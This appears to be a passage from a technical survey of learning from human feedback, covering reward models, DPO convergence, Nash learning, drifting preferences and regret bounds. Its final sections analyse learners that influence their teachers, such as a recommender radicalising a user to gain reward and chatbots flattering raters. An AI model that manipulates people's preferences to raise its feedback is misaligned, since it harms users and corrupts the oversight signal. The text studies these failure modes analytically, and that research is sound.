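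If the fitted function matches A\* exactly, maximising its sum as if it were a reward still gives an optimal policy, whatever the discount factor. This is because the best action in every state has an A\* of exactly 0 and every other action has a negative value, just as with labels of 0 and −1.

A fitted function is rarely perfect, though, and the undetermined constant can again cause problems. In the corridor with a reward of −1 per step, A\* is 0 for stepping right, −1 for bumping into the wall and −2 for stepping left in B. Suppose there is no discounting and the fit adds a constant c to all of these values.

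| c | Walk from A to Goal | One bump into the wall | One round trip, A to B and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |

With c = 0.5, the best action no longer scores 0, but the error is still harmless because no loop has a positive total reward. With c = 1.5, both loops do, so the learner can collect more than 3 by staying away from Goal for long enough. Knox and colleagues find that, in general, the damage depends on the highest total reward of any loop. A negative constant would instead make any quick ending attractive, including a pit.

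They recommend the simpler method of taking the action with the highest fitted value in each state, as TAMER does with its predictions. Adding the same constant to every fitted value then doesn't change which action is chosen.

Their analysis also changes how we might describe the training of chatbots. Raters compare possible replies, a reward model learns to score them, and the chatbot learns to write replies that score well. This training maximises the score of each reply separately, as if γ were 0, even though a conversation has many turns. That is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a good reply may matter mainly for what follows. If the score is an optimal advantage, it already includes the later consequences, so maximising it one reply at a time is correct. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the main method for training language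 models on human feedback can be derived from either model of preference. The algorithm is therefore the same, but only the advantage interpretation requires raters to have thought about the rest of the conversation.

### Scores that shift within minutes

A teacher who watches the learner live may find it easier to give a running score than to stop and compare clips. But the score they give the same behaviour can change within a session. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined recordings of 50 people who each trained learners in three video games, for 5 minutes in Bowling and 10 minutes each in Find Treasure and Hide and Seek. They gave feedback by moving continuously along a scale from −1 to 1.

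Ji and Chen used an image-recognition network to find clips that looked alike, and found that these clips often received very different scores. They suggest that people reward exploration at first and later expect the learner to head for the goal. The recordings fit this explanation, but they would look the same if people had been inattentive.

Suppose a teacher scores exploring at 0.6 early on and −0.2 later, and scores heading for the treasure at 0.9 early on and 0.3 later. Heading for the treasure is better at both times. But if 90% of the exploring happens early and 90% of the treasure-seeking happens late, the average scores are 0.52 for exploring and 0.36 for treasure-seeking. A model that predicts the score would then wrongly rank exploring higher.

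Pref-GUIDE compares scores only within windows of ten consecutive clips, which together last about 5 seconds. Each window gives 45 pairs, and the clip with the higher score in each pair counts as preferred. If the two scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, Pref-GUIDE records a tie. It then fits a reward model to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. The learner keeps training with this model after the person has left, for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the other games.

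Ji and Chen compared Pref-GUIDE with GUIDE, the earlier system that had produced the recordings and that predicts the raw scores. Pref-GUIDE did better in all three games with feedback from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests. With feedback from all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. Removing either the windows or the ties made the results worse.

A second version has the 50 people's reward models vote on each pair of clips and trains a new model on the vote shares. It did best in every game with both groups, and in Find Treasure and Hide and Seek it beat a reward function designed by experts.

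A drawback of the windows is that clips from early and late in training are never paired. If a teacher saw only exploring at first and only treasure-seeking later, no comparison would link the two, and their relative value would depend on how the network generalised. The experiment also measured success by the games' own scores, which the learner had partly received as reward while the person was present. Voting is a sensible way to improve such a score, but it replaces each person's standard with the group's, so a teacher who wanted something unusual would be outvoted.

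### A convergence theorem for language models

None of these experiments proves that the cycle of comparing and refitting ends at a particular policy. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove that it does for on-policy direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way of training language models, the programs behind chatbots. DPO uses no separate reward model and instead raises the probability of preferred responses relative to a starting model. In the on-policy version, each round the current model writes pairs of responses, raters compare them, and DPO refits the model to the new comparisons.

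The theorem concerns convergence to the target policy

π\*(a|x) ∝ π₀(a|x) · e^(r\*(x,a)/β)

where x is a prompt, a is a response, π₀ is the starting model, r\* is the raters' hidden reward function, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. The main assumptions are:

- The raters' answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a single r\* that never changes.
- Each response is a complete task, with no later turns to consider.
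- The model adjusts its probabilities through a weighted sum of fixed features, and some set of weights within a distance R of the starting point gives the target exactly.
- The target policy's responses vary enough in every feature for comparisons to reveal all the weights.
- Each round has enough comparisons for the starting model's coverage of the target. Kim and colleagues measure coverage by a number C, which is large when the model rarely writes the responses that would reveal the target.

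With K rounds of n comparisons each, the squared error in the weights is then, with high probability, at most the larger of R²η^(2K), where η is below 1, and roughly R²/n, leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the features. If η is 0.5, the bound on the distance to the target halves with each round until it reaches the limit set by n.

The speed comes from better data. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the starting model writes the better one once in 1,000 times. Of 1,000 pairs sampled from that model, about 2 will contain both responses. If the first round raises the better response's probability to 10%, about 180 of the next 1,000 pairs will contain both, so the next refit can use far more comparisons between the two.

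A method that compares only the starting model's responses needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to get within ε of the target. The on-policy method needs about C·ln(R/ε) or R²/ε², whichever is larger. With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 1,000,000 and about 39,000 comparisons. The proof's constants are large and grow with the number of features, so the formulas are more useful for comparing the two methods than for planning how many raters to hire.

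However, the target in this theorem may differ considerably from what the raters want. Suppose they prefer the better of two responses 73% of the time, which means a reward gap of 1. With β = 0.1, the target policy gives that response 96% of the time. With β = 1, it does so only 0.27% of the time, because the starting model almost never gave that response. Training with β = 1 could therefore converge to the target and still produce a model that nearly always gives the response most raters like less.

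Kim and colleagues show that a related method, which measures each round's changes from the previous round's model, never settles on π\*. This method lets the model move further, and each round multiplies the odds by the same factor again. In the limit, the model gives only the response with the highest reward. A designer who wants the highest reward might accept that, but the model would no longer reflect how closely the raters were divided.

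For an actual language model, the theorem supports collecting new comparisons during training, and Kim and colleagues report experiments in which this worked better than using a fixed set. The theorem does not guarantee that a large neural network will reach π\*, because such a network's features are not fixed. If the raters make systematic mistakes, the model converges to their mistaken preferences.

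An algorithm can learn from comparisons without assuming the Bradley–Terry formula. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) assumes only that raters become more likely to prefer the run with the higher return as the difference in return grows, following a smooth function that the learner doesn't know. The algorithm makes a small random change to the policy and asks raters to compare runs from before and after. If most votes favour the change, the policy moves in that direction, and otherwise it moves the opposite way. This works in tasks with many steps, but the proof shows only that the policy approaches a stationary point, where small changes no longer raise the return noticeably. The proof also assumes that each run has a fixed return.

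### When no reward fits

All of these methods assume that some reward function lies behind the comparisons. But a teacher can have a fixed standard that no reward function describes. Suppose the teacher prefers whichever of two replies is better on at least two of three criteria, and three replies rank as follows:

| Reply | Accuracy | Brevity | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
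| Y | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Z | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

A teacher who prefers whichever of two responses is better on more criteria may have preferences that no reward function can match. For example, response X might beat Y on accuracy and brevity, Y beat Z on accuracy and politeness, and Z beat X on brevity and politeness. A reward function would then have to give X more than Y, Y more than Z, and Z more than X, which is impossible. The same cycle appears if three raters each care about only one criterion and the majority decides, even though each rater's own ranking is consistent.

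Suppose the teacher prefers Z to X, Y to Z and X to Y, each 70% of the time. If all pairs are equally common, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the three replies the same reward, so every policy is optimal under the fitted reward although the teacher has a clear preference in every pair. If the learner instead refits only to recent comparisons, its policy may never settle, even with the teacher's preferences fixed. While it mostly writes X, the comparisons push it towards Z, then towards Y, and then back to X.

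Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward function with a preference model, which predicts how often people prefer one response to another. Two policies then play a game in which each writes a response, and each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response. The method looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither side can gain by switching. The game is symmetric, so if there are finitely many possible responses and policies can choose among them at random, it has an equilibrium in which both sides use the same policy. People prefer this policy's responses to any other policy's at least half the time.

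Suppose people prefer reply X to reply Y 90% of the time, Y to Z 60% of the time, and Z to X 70% of the time. The equilibrium policy writes X with probability 1/7, Y with 2/7 and Z with 4/7. Each reply wins exactly half the time against this mixture. Z is the most common even though X has the most decisive win, because only Z beats X, and a policy that wrote X more often would lose to Z.

If a single reward function explains the preferences, the equilibrium is to write the response with the highest reward. The game then gives the same answer as reward maximisation, and it still has an equilibrium when no single reward function explains the preferences. Two policies that each keep switching to beat the other can cycle forever without reaching the equilibrium, but averaging the policies over time can fix this. Nash learning also pulls the policy towards a reference model, which helps it converge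 but moves the equilibrium, much as β moves the target in DPO.

The teacher in this example has no preferred policy, because whichever reply the learner writes, most people would have preferred one of the other two. The equilibrium is instead a policy that no majority would vote to replace, as long as the preferences stay the same.

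## What can be guaranteed when the teacher's target changes?

Suppose the teacher in the corridor wants the learner at Goal for 50 days, then wants it to wait in A for the next 50 while painters work on Goal. A learner that had converged to going right in both cells would satisfy the teacher on each of the first 50 days and on none of the next 50. A learner that never settles on one policy, but takes two days to adjust to a change, would fail the teacher on only two days. When the teacher's target changes, it therefore makes more sense to measure how much the learner loses by not following the current target exactly than to ask whether it converges to one policy.

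### Loss against the best policy at each moment

Regret is the reward a learner misses compared with some benchmark. Static regret compares the learner with the single policy that would have done best over the whole period. Dynamic regret compares it with the best policy for each round t:

Dynamic regret = Σ [ V\*ₜ − Vₜ(πₜ) ]

Here V\*ₜ is the highest value any policy could have under the reward function of round t, and Vₜ(πₜ) is the value of the learner's policy under the same function.

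If the learner in the corridor gets a reward of 1 for each day it does what the teacher wants, the best single policy gets 50 over the 100 days. The learner that always goes to Goal also gets 50, so its static regret is 0. But doing what the teacher wants every day would have given it 100, so its dynamic regret is 50. The learner that takes two days to adapt has a dynamic regret of only 2. In *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, Wei and Luo (2021) call dynamic regret much more meaningful than static regret when the environment changes.

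If the standard never changes, the two measures agree. If regret then grows more slowly than time, the learner's average loss shrinks towards zero, which is close to convergence. Even if the target keeps moving, a learner whose dynamic regret grows more slowly than time does nearly as well as possible in almost every round.

### How the loss grows with the amount of change

No learner can keep up with a teacher who wants something unrelated every minute, so any guarantee has to depend on how much the rewards change. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, measure this with a "variation budget", Δ. They compare each episode (one run of the task) with the next, find the largest change in any action's reward at each step, and add up these changes over all of training. The budget also includes changes in the transition probabilities, but a teacher who changes their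 mind alters only the rewards.

With rewards between 0 and 1, their algorithm's dynamic regret is, with high probability, at most about

(S · A · Δ)^(1/3) · H · T^(2/3)

leaving out constants and logarithms. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps in an episode, and T is the total number of steps. Mao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee much less. Their lower bound is the same except that it has H^(2/3) in place of H.

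The powers of Δ and T come from a tradeoff in how long the learner keeps old information. Mao and colleagues' algorithm is a form of Q-learning that erases its table at regular intervals, say every W steps. Learning a fixed task from scratch typically loses about √W in reward per interval, and there are T/W intervals, so relearning loses about T/√W in total. Between restarts, the learner relies on information up to W steps old, so each unit of change can mislead it for up to W steps, for a total loss of about WΔ. Setting W = (T/Δ)^(2/3) makes both losses equal to Δ^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

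For a million steps, ignoring the factors for states, actions and episode length, this gives:

| Total change Δ | Steps between restarts | Bound on total loss | Average loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 2,500 | 20,000 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

Eight times as much change only doubles the bound. The bound in the last row guarantees nothing, because a learner can't lose more than 1 per step anyway.

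The average loss per step depends on Δ/T, the rate of change. If a teacher changes their mind only a limited number of times, Δ stays fixed while T grows, and the average loss shrinks towards zero. If the teacher's standard keeps drifting at a steady rate, Δ grows in proportion to T, and the bound on the average loss doesn't shrink with more training. In the third row, the learner could keep losing a tenth of a point per step indefinitely.

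A designer rarely knows Δ in advance, and Wei and Luo's method doesn't require it. They schedule copies of an ordinary learning algorithm to run for different lengths of time, so that the shorter runs can catch large changes quickly. In most settings their bound is the smaller of √(LT) and Δ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √T, where L is the number of periods in which nothing changes. Suppose a teacher makes three complete reversals in a million steps, so that L = 4 and Δ = 3. The first expression is then 2,000 and the second about 15,400. The bound can therefore be much lower for a few sudden changes of mind than for a gradual drift of the same total size.

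The loss grows in the same way if the teacher only makes comparisons. For a learner that repeatedly picks two of K options and is told which is better, *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2021) gives an upper bound on the loss proportional to V^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) and a matching lower bound, where V is the total change in the preferences.

These guarantees apply to drift in the strict sense, because Wei and Luo's model assumes that the environment fixes the whole sequence of reward functions before the learner starts. This assumption fails if feedback depends on the learner's behaviour, as in the virtual-dog experiment, or if the teacher's standard changes because of the learner. Like the Q-learning theorem, the bounds concern only the feedback-optimal policy, which may not be the target.

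Restarting would also frustrate a human teacher, because Mao and colleagues' algorithm resets every value to its maximum and so retries even actions the teacher has already punished. In *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025) restart only when recent rewards suggest that relearning would be worthwhile, and they raise each value only by the maximum amount it could have changed. In simulations without human teachers, these changes cut dynamic regret by 74% in randomly generated tasks and by 91% in a task designed to be hard to explore.

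### Forgetting old labels

A learner can also forget gradually, by giving recent labels more weight. Suppose 100 labels of +1 have brought its estimate for stepping right in B to +1. The teacher then changes their mind and labels the same step −1 from then on. After each label h, the learner updates its estimate x as in Q-learning, with a step size (learning rate) of α:

x ← x + α (h − x)

With a constant step size of α = 0.2, four new labels change the sign of the estimate, which goes from 1 to 0.6, 0.28, 0.02 and then −0.18. A learner that keeps a plain average of all the labels is still at 0.92 after four new labels and becomes negative only with the 101st. If TAMER corrects a fixed share of each error, old labels lose weight as they do with the constant step size. Advise, which counts labels, changes sign as slowly as the average.

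The constant step size works because it gives older labels less weight. The latest label has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, the one before that 0.128, and so on. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) applies the same idea to preference optimisation, multiplying a comparison's weight by a fixed factor for each time step that has passed since the rater made it.

A constant step size prevents the noise in the teacher's labels from averaging out as it would with a shrinking step size. The estimate's variance instead levels off at α/(2 − α) times the variance of a single label. For α = 0.2 this is one ninth, so even after thousands of labels the estimate is no more accurate than an average of nine. A constant step size also violates the Robbins–Monro condition, so the proof that Q-learning converges no longer applies.

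| Step size α | New labels needed to change sign | As accurate as an average of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 labels |
| 0.2 | 4 | 9 labels |
| 0.05 | 14 | 39 labels |
| 0.01 | 69 | 199 labels |

If four labels are enough to make a learner respond to a change in the teacher's target, four mistaken labels can make it respond to a change that never happened. If a teacher presses the wrong key one time in five, the chance that any given four labels are all wrong is 1 in 625, so over a long training run the learner will sometimes reverse a correct judgement. The best step size depends on how fast the teacher's standard drifts and how noisy the labels are, and neither is usually known.

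Keeping all the old data is usually worse, though, if the change is large. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) includes a simulated pendulum whose motor's maximum force halves after the tenth run. A learner that treated the dynamics as fixed kept incurring losses at a steady rate, while two that discarded old data adapted. This test changed the pendulum's dynamics, not the reward, but the choice of how much old data to keep is the same.

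### Corrections after acting

Forgetting helps only if new information arrives. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model assistants that keep written notes about what each user likes. The assistant can ask a question before it acts, such as which drink the user prefers, and the user can correct it afterwards if it brings the wrong one.

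Their main result on drift concerns a user who makes T requests and whose preferences change at most K times. In the worst case, an assistant that ignores corrections makes mistakes in proportion to T. An assistant that updates its notes after the first error following each change makes on the order of K mistakes, and at most K in the idealised proof.

The difference comes from using the teacher's corrections. Suppose a user switches from coffee to tea once, at a random moment during 1,000 requests, and the requests look the same before and after. An assistant that learns from corrections makes one mistake and then switches to tea. An assistant that ignores them can do no better than switch at a time chosen in advance. The best time is halfway through, which is on average 250 requests too early or too late, so this assistant makes about 250 mistakes (T/4 for T requests).

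The guarantee of one mistake per change depends on several assumptions:

- The user's preferences stay constant between changes.
- The assistant's information already settles what to do on each request, so mistakes come only from outdated notes.
- A correction tells the assistant enough to get every later request right until the next change.
- Corrections are never mistaken.

The third assumption requires a lot of work from the teacher. If a user with ten drinks to choose from only says "wrong", the assistant may make nine mistakes before it finds the new favourite. In the corridor, if the learner has a separate entry for each cell, learning that it should now step left in A doesn't help it decide what to do in B. With many states, a single change of mind could therefore require many corrections.

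Mistaken corrections would be worse still. An assistant that updates completely after a single error, as with a step size of 1, believes whatever the user said last. If a user wrongly objects to 5% of correct actions, over 1,000 requests the assistant will adopt a wrong preference roughly 50 times and make at least one real mistake each time. Its loss is then proportional to T again, with a smaller constant. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly handle inconsistent or mistaken feedback.

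The lower bound also seems to depend on the assistant not knowing that the target might change. Liang and colleagues call a request ambiguous if even the best guess has a substantial chance of being wrong. An assistant that knew a switch was coming at a random time would find most of the requests in the coffee example ambiguous, and could ask before acting. Liang and colleagues also show that a suitable question with m possible answers cuts the chance of error by a factor of m, so after k such questions the chance is at most 1/m^k. If 300 of the 1,000 requests are ambiguous and the assistant asks two such questions about each, with four possible answers per question, it should make at most about 19 mistakes on them (300/16).

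Liang and colleagues tested their assistants on 40 simulated users with household requests and 20 with online shopping requests. Language models played the users, and in the shopping task fixed rules judged each purchase. The assistants first learned each user's preferences with feedback, then took a test without feedback. The experimenters then replaced the preferences with new ones and repeated both stages. The table gives the percentage of test requests that each assistant handled correctly.

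| Assistant | Household, old preferences | Household, new preferences | Shopping, old preferences | Shopping, new preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions before acting only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections after acting only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household task, the assistant that could only ask questions did worse after the change than one with no memory. Its notes made it confident, so it stopped asking. But the same kind of assistant improved in the shopping task after the change, so outdated notes don't always do this much harm. Corrections brought the clearest benefit in both tasks.

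Even the best assistants got about three requests in ten wrong after a whole stage of learning the new preferences. This is far from one mistake per change. Each simulated user changed many preferences at once, and in the shopping task a correction identified only the feature that had ruled out the purchase.

### Change of mind or inconsistency?

The simulated users switched completely between two stages of an experiment. Real people may drift gradually, or may simply answer the same question differently on different days. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) tracked people's moral judgements for up to two weeks. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, and the patient's drinking before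 diagnosis.

Keswani and colleagues recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. They analysed the 404 who passed every attention check and completed at least three. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, in a new order and layout each time so that participants would not recognise them.

Participants departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs. People who weighed more features or took longer to decide were also less consistent. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is related to how people make their decisions, so it is not just random noise.

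That doesn't show that anyone's standard changed, because under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person with a fixed reward function also answers less consistently when the options are closer in value. A reward gap of 2.75 would produce the less common answer 6% of the time and a gap of 1.4 would produce it 20% of the time, so different gaps alone could account for the whole observed range.

The order of the answers could help a little to separate the two explanations. Suppose someone answers the same comparison twice in each of five sessions, choosing patient A eight times and patient B twice. If both Bs come in the last session, the person may have changed their mind. If one comes in the first session and the other in the fourth, it looks more like inconsistency. Both records have 80% stability by Keswani and colleagues' measure. If the two Bs fall at random among the ten answers, both will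 land in the last session one time in 45, so a study with hundreds of such records will contain some apparent changes of mind that are due to chance.

Better evidence of real change comes from comparing whole sessions. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models agreed on 10,000 random comparisons. Each model was fitted to only 60 answers, so some disagreement would occur even if the person's preferences hadn't changed. But agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, which sampling error alone doesn't explain. The correlation was weak (ρ = −0.12), so the time between sessions accounted for little of the disagreement.

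Less stable people were harder to predict, whatever the cause of their instability. Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on both measures, how consistently they answered repeated questions and how well their models agreed. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were less stable on both measures than for the 147 who were more stable on both. In three of four tests, predictions for the less stable group also got worse as more time passed since training, as one would expect if at least some of these people were really drifting.

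It is hard to know how a learner should respond. The more stable participants came to rely more heavily on the feature they considered most important. If they were getting tired and taking a shortcut, their earlier answers are the better guide, but if they were working out what they really thought, the later ones are. A learner with a large step size follows the later answers either way. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers can't settle the matter from choices alone and need to collect people's reasons as well.

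Response times might supply some of the missing information, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied a simplified language-model architecture that infers a new person's reward function from that person's comparisons. They proved that its predictions can stay biased even with unlimited comparisons, and that adding response times removes the bias. A quick reversal of an earlier answer might also be better evidence of a changed standard than a slow one, though they didn't test this.

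### A person who is still learning what they want

People may also behave differently over time because they are finding out what they like. Someone who moves to a new town might try three cafés before settling on one, although their taste in coffee hasn't changed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from watching such a person. The person starts out not knowing their own reward function, which is fixed, and learns about it from the rewards they receive. The observer sees what the person does but not the rewards.

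The first model treats the person as a "no-regret" learner. The person's total loss compared with always choosing the best action grows more slowly than time, so the average loss shrinks towards zero. The person may explore, and the observer doesn't need to know how.

The observer can keep track of the best action by predicting that it is whatever the person did last time. If the person's total loss after T choices is at most f(T), and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then acting on these predictions loses at most 1 + f(T). The extra 1 is the most the observer can lose on the first guess, after which it repeats the person's choices one step late. For example, if f(T) is √T, over 10,000 café visits the person loses at most 100 and the observer at most 101, or about 0.01 per visit. In a task with several states, the observer copies the person's last action in each state, and the extra 1 becomes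 the number of states.

The reward function can't be recovered this way. Suppose the person goes to café A every day from the start. A might be worth 1 to them and the other two cafés nothing, or all three might be worth the same and they go to A out of habit. They have no regret and behave identically in both cases, so any estimate of the rewards must be badly wrong in at least one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for every prediction method there is a no-regret learner for whom the total error grows in proportion to time. An observer who knows only the best action can't tell where the person should go if A closes.

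The observer can learn more if the person keeps making informative mistakes. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second model, the person chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βR̂), where R̂ is their current estimate of its reward and β is a known measure of how consistently they choose the option they think is better. With β = 1 and two cafés, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to visits instead of comparisons. As the person's estimates become accurate, the observer can infer the differences between the rewards from how often the person chooses each action. The observer can average over all past choices, because the early ones, made when the person knew little, become a shrinking share of the total. If the person learns quickly enough, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero.

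This requires the person to keep visiting the worse café forever, at exactly the rate the formula predicts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that real people may not fit that model.

These results concern the behaviour of a person who is being observed but isn't trying to teach anyone. They don't carry over directly to feedback, which could be more informative. A teacher could say that café B is the next best choice without going there, although a teacher who has just moved to town would be guessing.

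## What if the learner changes what the teacher wants?

The newcomer who tried three cafés was finding out what they already liked. If an assistant had taken them to the same café every morning, they might have grown fond of it and approved of the assistant's choice. The guarantees for drifting targets don't cover this case. A learner that can influence its teacher can also keep its losses low by bringing the target closer to what it already does.

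### A decision process with changing standards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover this. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has states and actions as usual, plus a set of "cognitive states" θ that the person can be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges the learner, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition function

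T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state together. An action can therefore move the person's standard in the same way that a step right moves the learner from A to B.

To separate influence from drift, Carroll and colleagues compare how the person's standards change under the learner's policy with how they would change if the learner always did nothing. They count any difference as influence.

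It can still be clear what the learner should do when the teacher's standard changes. If a teacher in the corridor comes to care twice as much about reaching Goal, going right is still best. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP "normatively ambiguous" when no single policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have.

In their main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his original outlook. His two standards give these rewards per step:

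| Bob's standard | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob never wants to see conspiracy content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, while the influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he were to stop being one. No policy is optimal by both standards, so the case is ambiguous.

Suppose the system interacts with Bob for three steps, starting with his original standard. Its total reward depends on which standard scores each step:

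| Standard that scores each step | Always do nothing | Always show the content |
|---|---|---|
| The one he holds at that step ("real-time reward") | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| The one he held at the start ("initial reward") | 30 | −300 |

A system gets more real-time reward if it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that learn from clicks maximise something close to real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

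Q-learning would still converge here if the learner could observe Bob's current standard. A designer could then add that standard to the state, which would make real-time reward an ordinary fixed reward function, and the Q-learning theorem would apply. For any discount factor γ above 0.55, the resulting policy would be to show Bob the content at every step.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the original Bob could object more strongly. But even if he set the penalty for his first exposure at 1,000 instead of 100, real-time reward would still favour influencing him in interactions of 13 steps or more. He could raise the penalty further for longer interactions, but the influenced Bob could raise his own scores in response. Adding the two Bobs' scores also assumes that they use the same scale, which is hard to check.

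The initial reward objective protects Bob in this example because every step is scored by his original standard. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his reward function, the best policy under this objective is to keep him one. If he later started to doubt the theories on his own, the system would draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". A therapy chatbot could cause lock-in if it learned what a client approves of while the client still endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought.

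### Eight choices of standard

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in the standard that scores each step. They test them on Bob and on several other examples, including these two:

- Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it unless his assistant encourages him. If he does become a poet, he will dislike the life and rate it −10 per step.
- A news reader enjoys a clickbait article more than ordinary news at first, but it leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations. Here ordinary news counts as doing nothing.

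The table shows the best policy under each objective, assuming that Bob starts with his original standard.

| Objective | Standard that scores each step | Bob | Derek | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The one held at that step | Influence | Do nothing | News until the last step, then clickbait |
| Final | The one held at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step | News |
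| Initial | The one held at the start | Do nothing | Influence | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have held without the learner | Do nothing | Influence | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | The one held at that step, with all influence forbidden | Do nothing | Do nothing | News |
| Myopic | The current one, ignoring later steps | Do nothing | Influence | Clickbait |
| Privileged | One that the designer picks as correct | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
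| ParetoUD | Every standard the person could come to hold | Do nothing | Do nothing | News |

Final reward gives the learner the most freedom to influence people, because the earlier standards don't count. Even with a single step, showing Bob the content would score 100 and doing nothing would score 10. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles this objective. Raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

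Derek's case shows that ignoring changes in the person's standard isn't enough. Under initial reward, the assistant gains nothing from changing what Derek wants. It changes him anyway, because being a poet scores highly by his original ambition, and becoming one makes him unhappy. Natural shifts reward has the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition if the assistant had done nothing.

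Making the learner myopic reliably fixed the problem of positive circuits, but it is less reliable against influence. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and it can remove the incentive for other influence. Influencing Bob, for instance, increases total reward only from the third step. But a myopic learner also ignores harmful later effects, which is why it picks clickbait. Long horizons can instead encourage influence. Carroll and colleagues consider people who can change from one standard to a second but not back. They prove that if the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, real-time reward will favour influence once the horizon is long enough.

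Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid undesirable influence in all three examples, and they do so by doing nothing. ParetoUD allows influence in principle. It accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction by every standard the person could hold (the "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability"). Among those policies, it picks one that can't be improved by one standard without getting worse by another. With Bob, any conspiracy content is worse than nothing by his original standard, so ParetoUD accepts only inaction.

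### Settling on a target that has moved

A learner and a teacher can settle down together even if the teacher would not have chosen the result beforehand. Suppose a machine adds sugar to someone's coffee, and the person gets used to whatever it serves. After a cup with a spoonfuls, their ideal for the next cup is

u = 1 + 0.5a.

The machine always serves the person's latest ideal. If the first cup has no sugar, the person's ideal is 1 spoonful. The machine serves 1, which raises the ideal to 1.5, and later cups raise it to 1.75, 1.875 and so on. The gap between the cup and the new ideal halves each time, and both approach 2, where the ideal equals the cup because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. If the machine had kept serving no sugar, the person would have kept wanting 1.

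The machine does very well by the measure used for drifting targets. The gaps between each cup and the ideal that follows it add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which never exceeds 2 spoonfuls, so the average gap shrinks to zero. Measured against the person's original ideal of 1, however, the machine ends up one spoonful off on every cup.

With a coefficient k between 0 and 1 in place of 0.5, the two settle at 1/(1 − k), so a person with k = 0.9 ends up wanting 10 spoonfuls. With k = 1, the ideal rises by one spoonful per cup and never settles. With k = 1.2, the ideal goes from 1 to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, rising faster with each cup. The equation does have a solution for k = 1.2, at −5 spoonfuls, but the process moves away from it, so repeated adjustment may not lead to an equilibrium even when one exists.

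### Retraining until nothing changes

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study this kind of feedback loop in general. In their model, the rewards and transition probabilities both depend on the learner's policy. The learner deploys a policy, observes how the environment changes, finds the best policy for the new environment, and repeats. A policy is "performatively stable" if it is optimal in the environment it produces. Two spoonfuls is a performatively stable policy.

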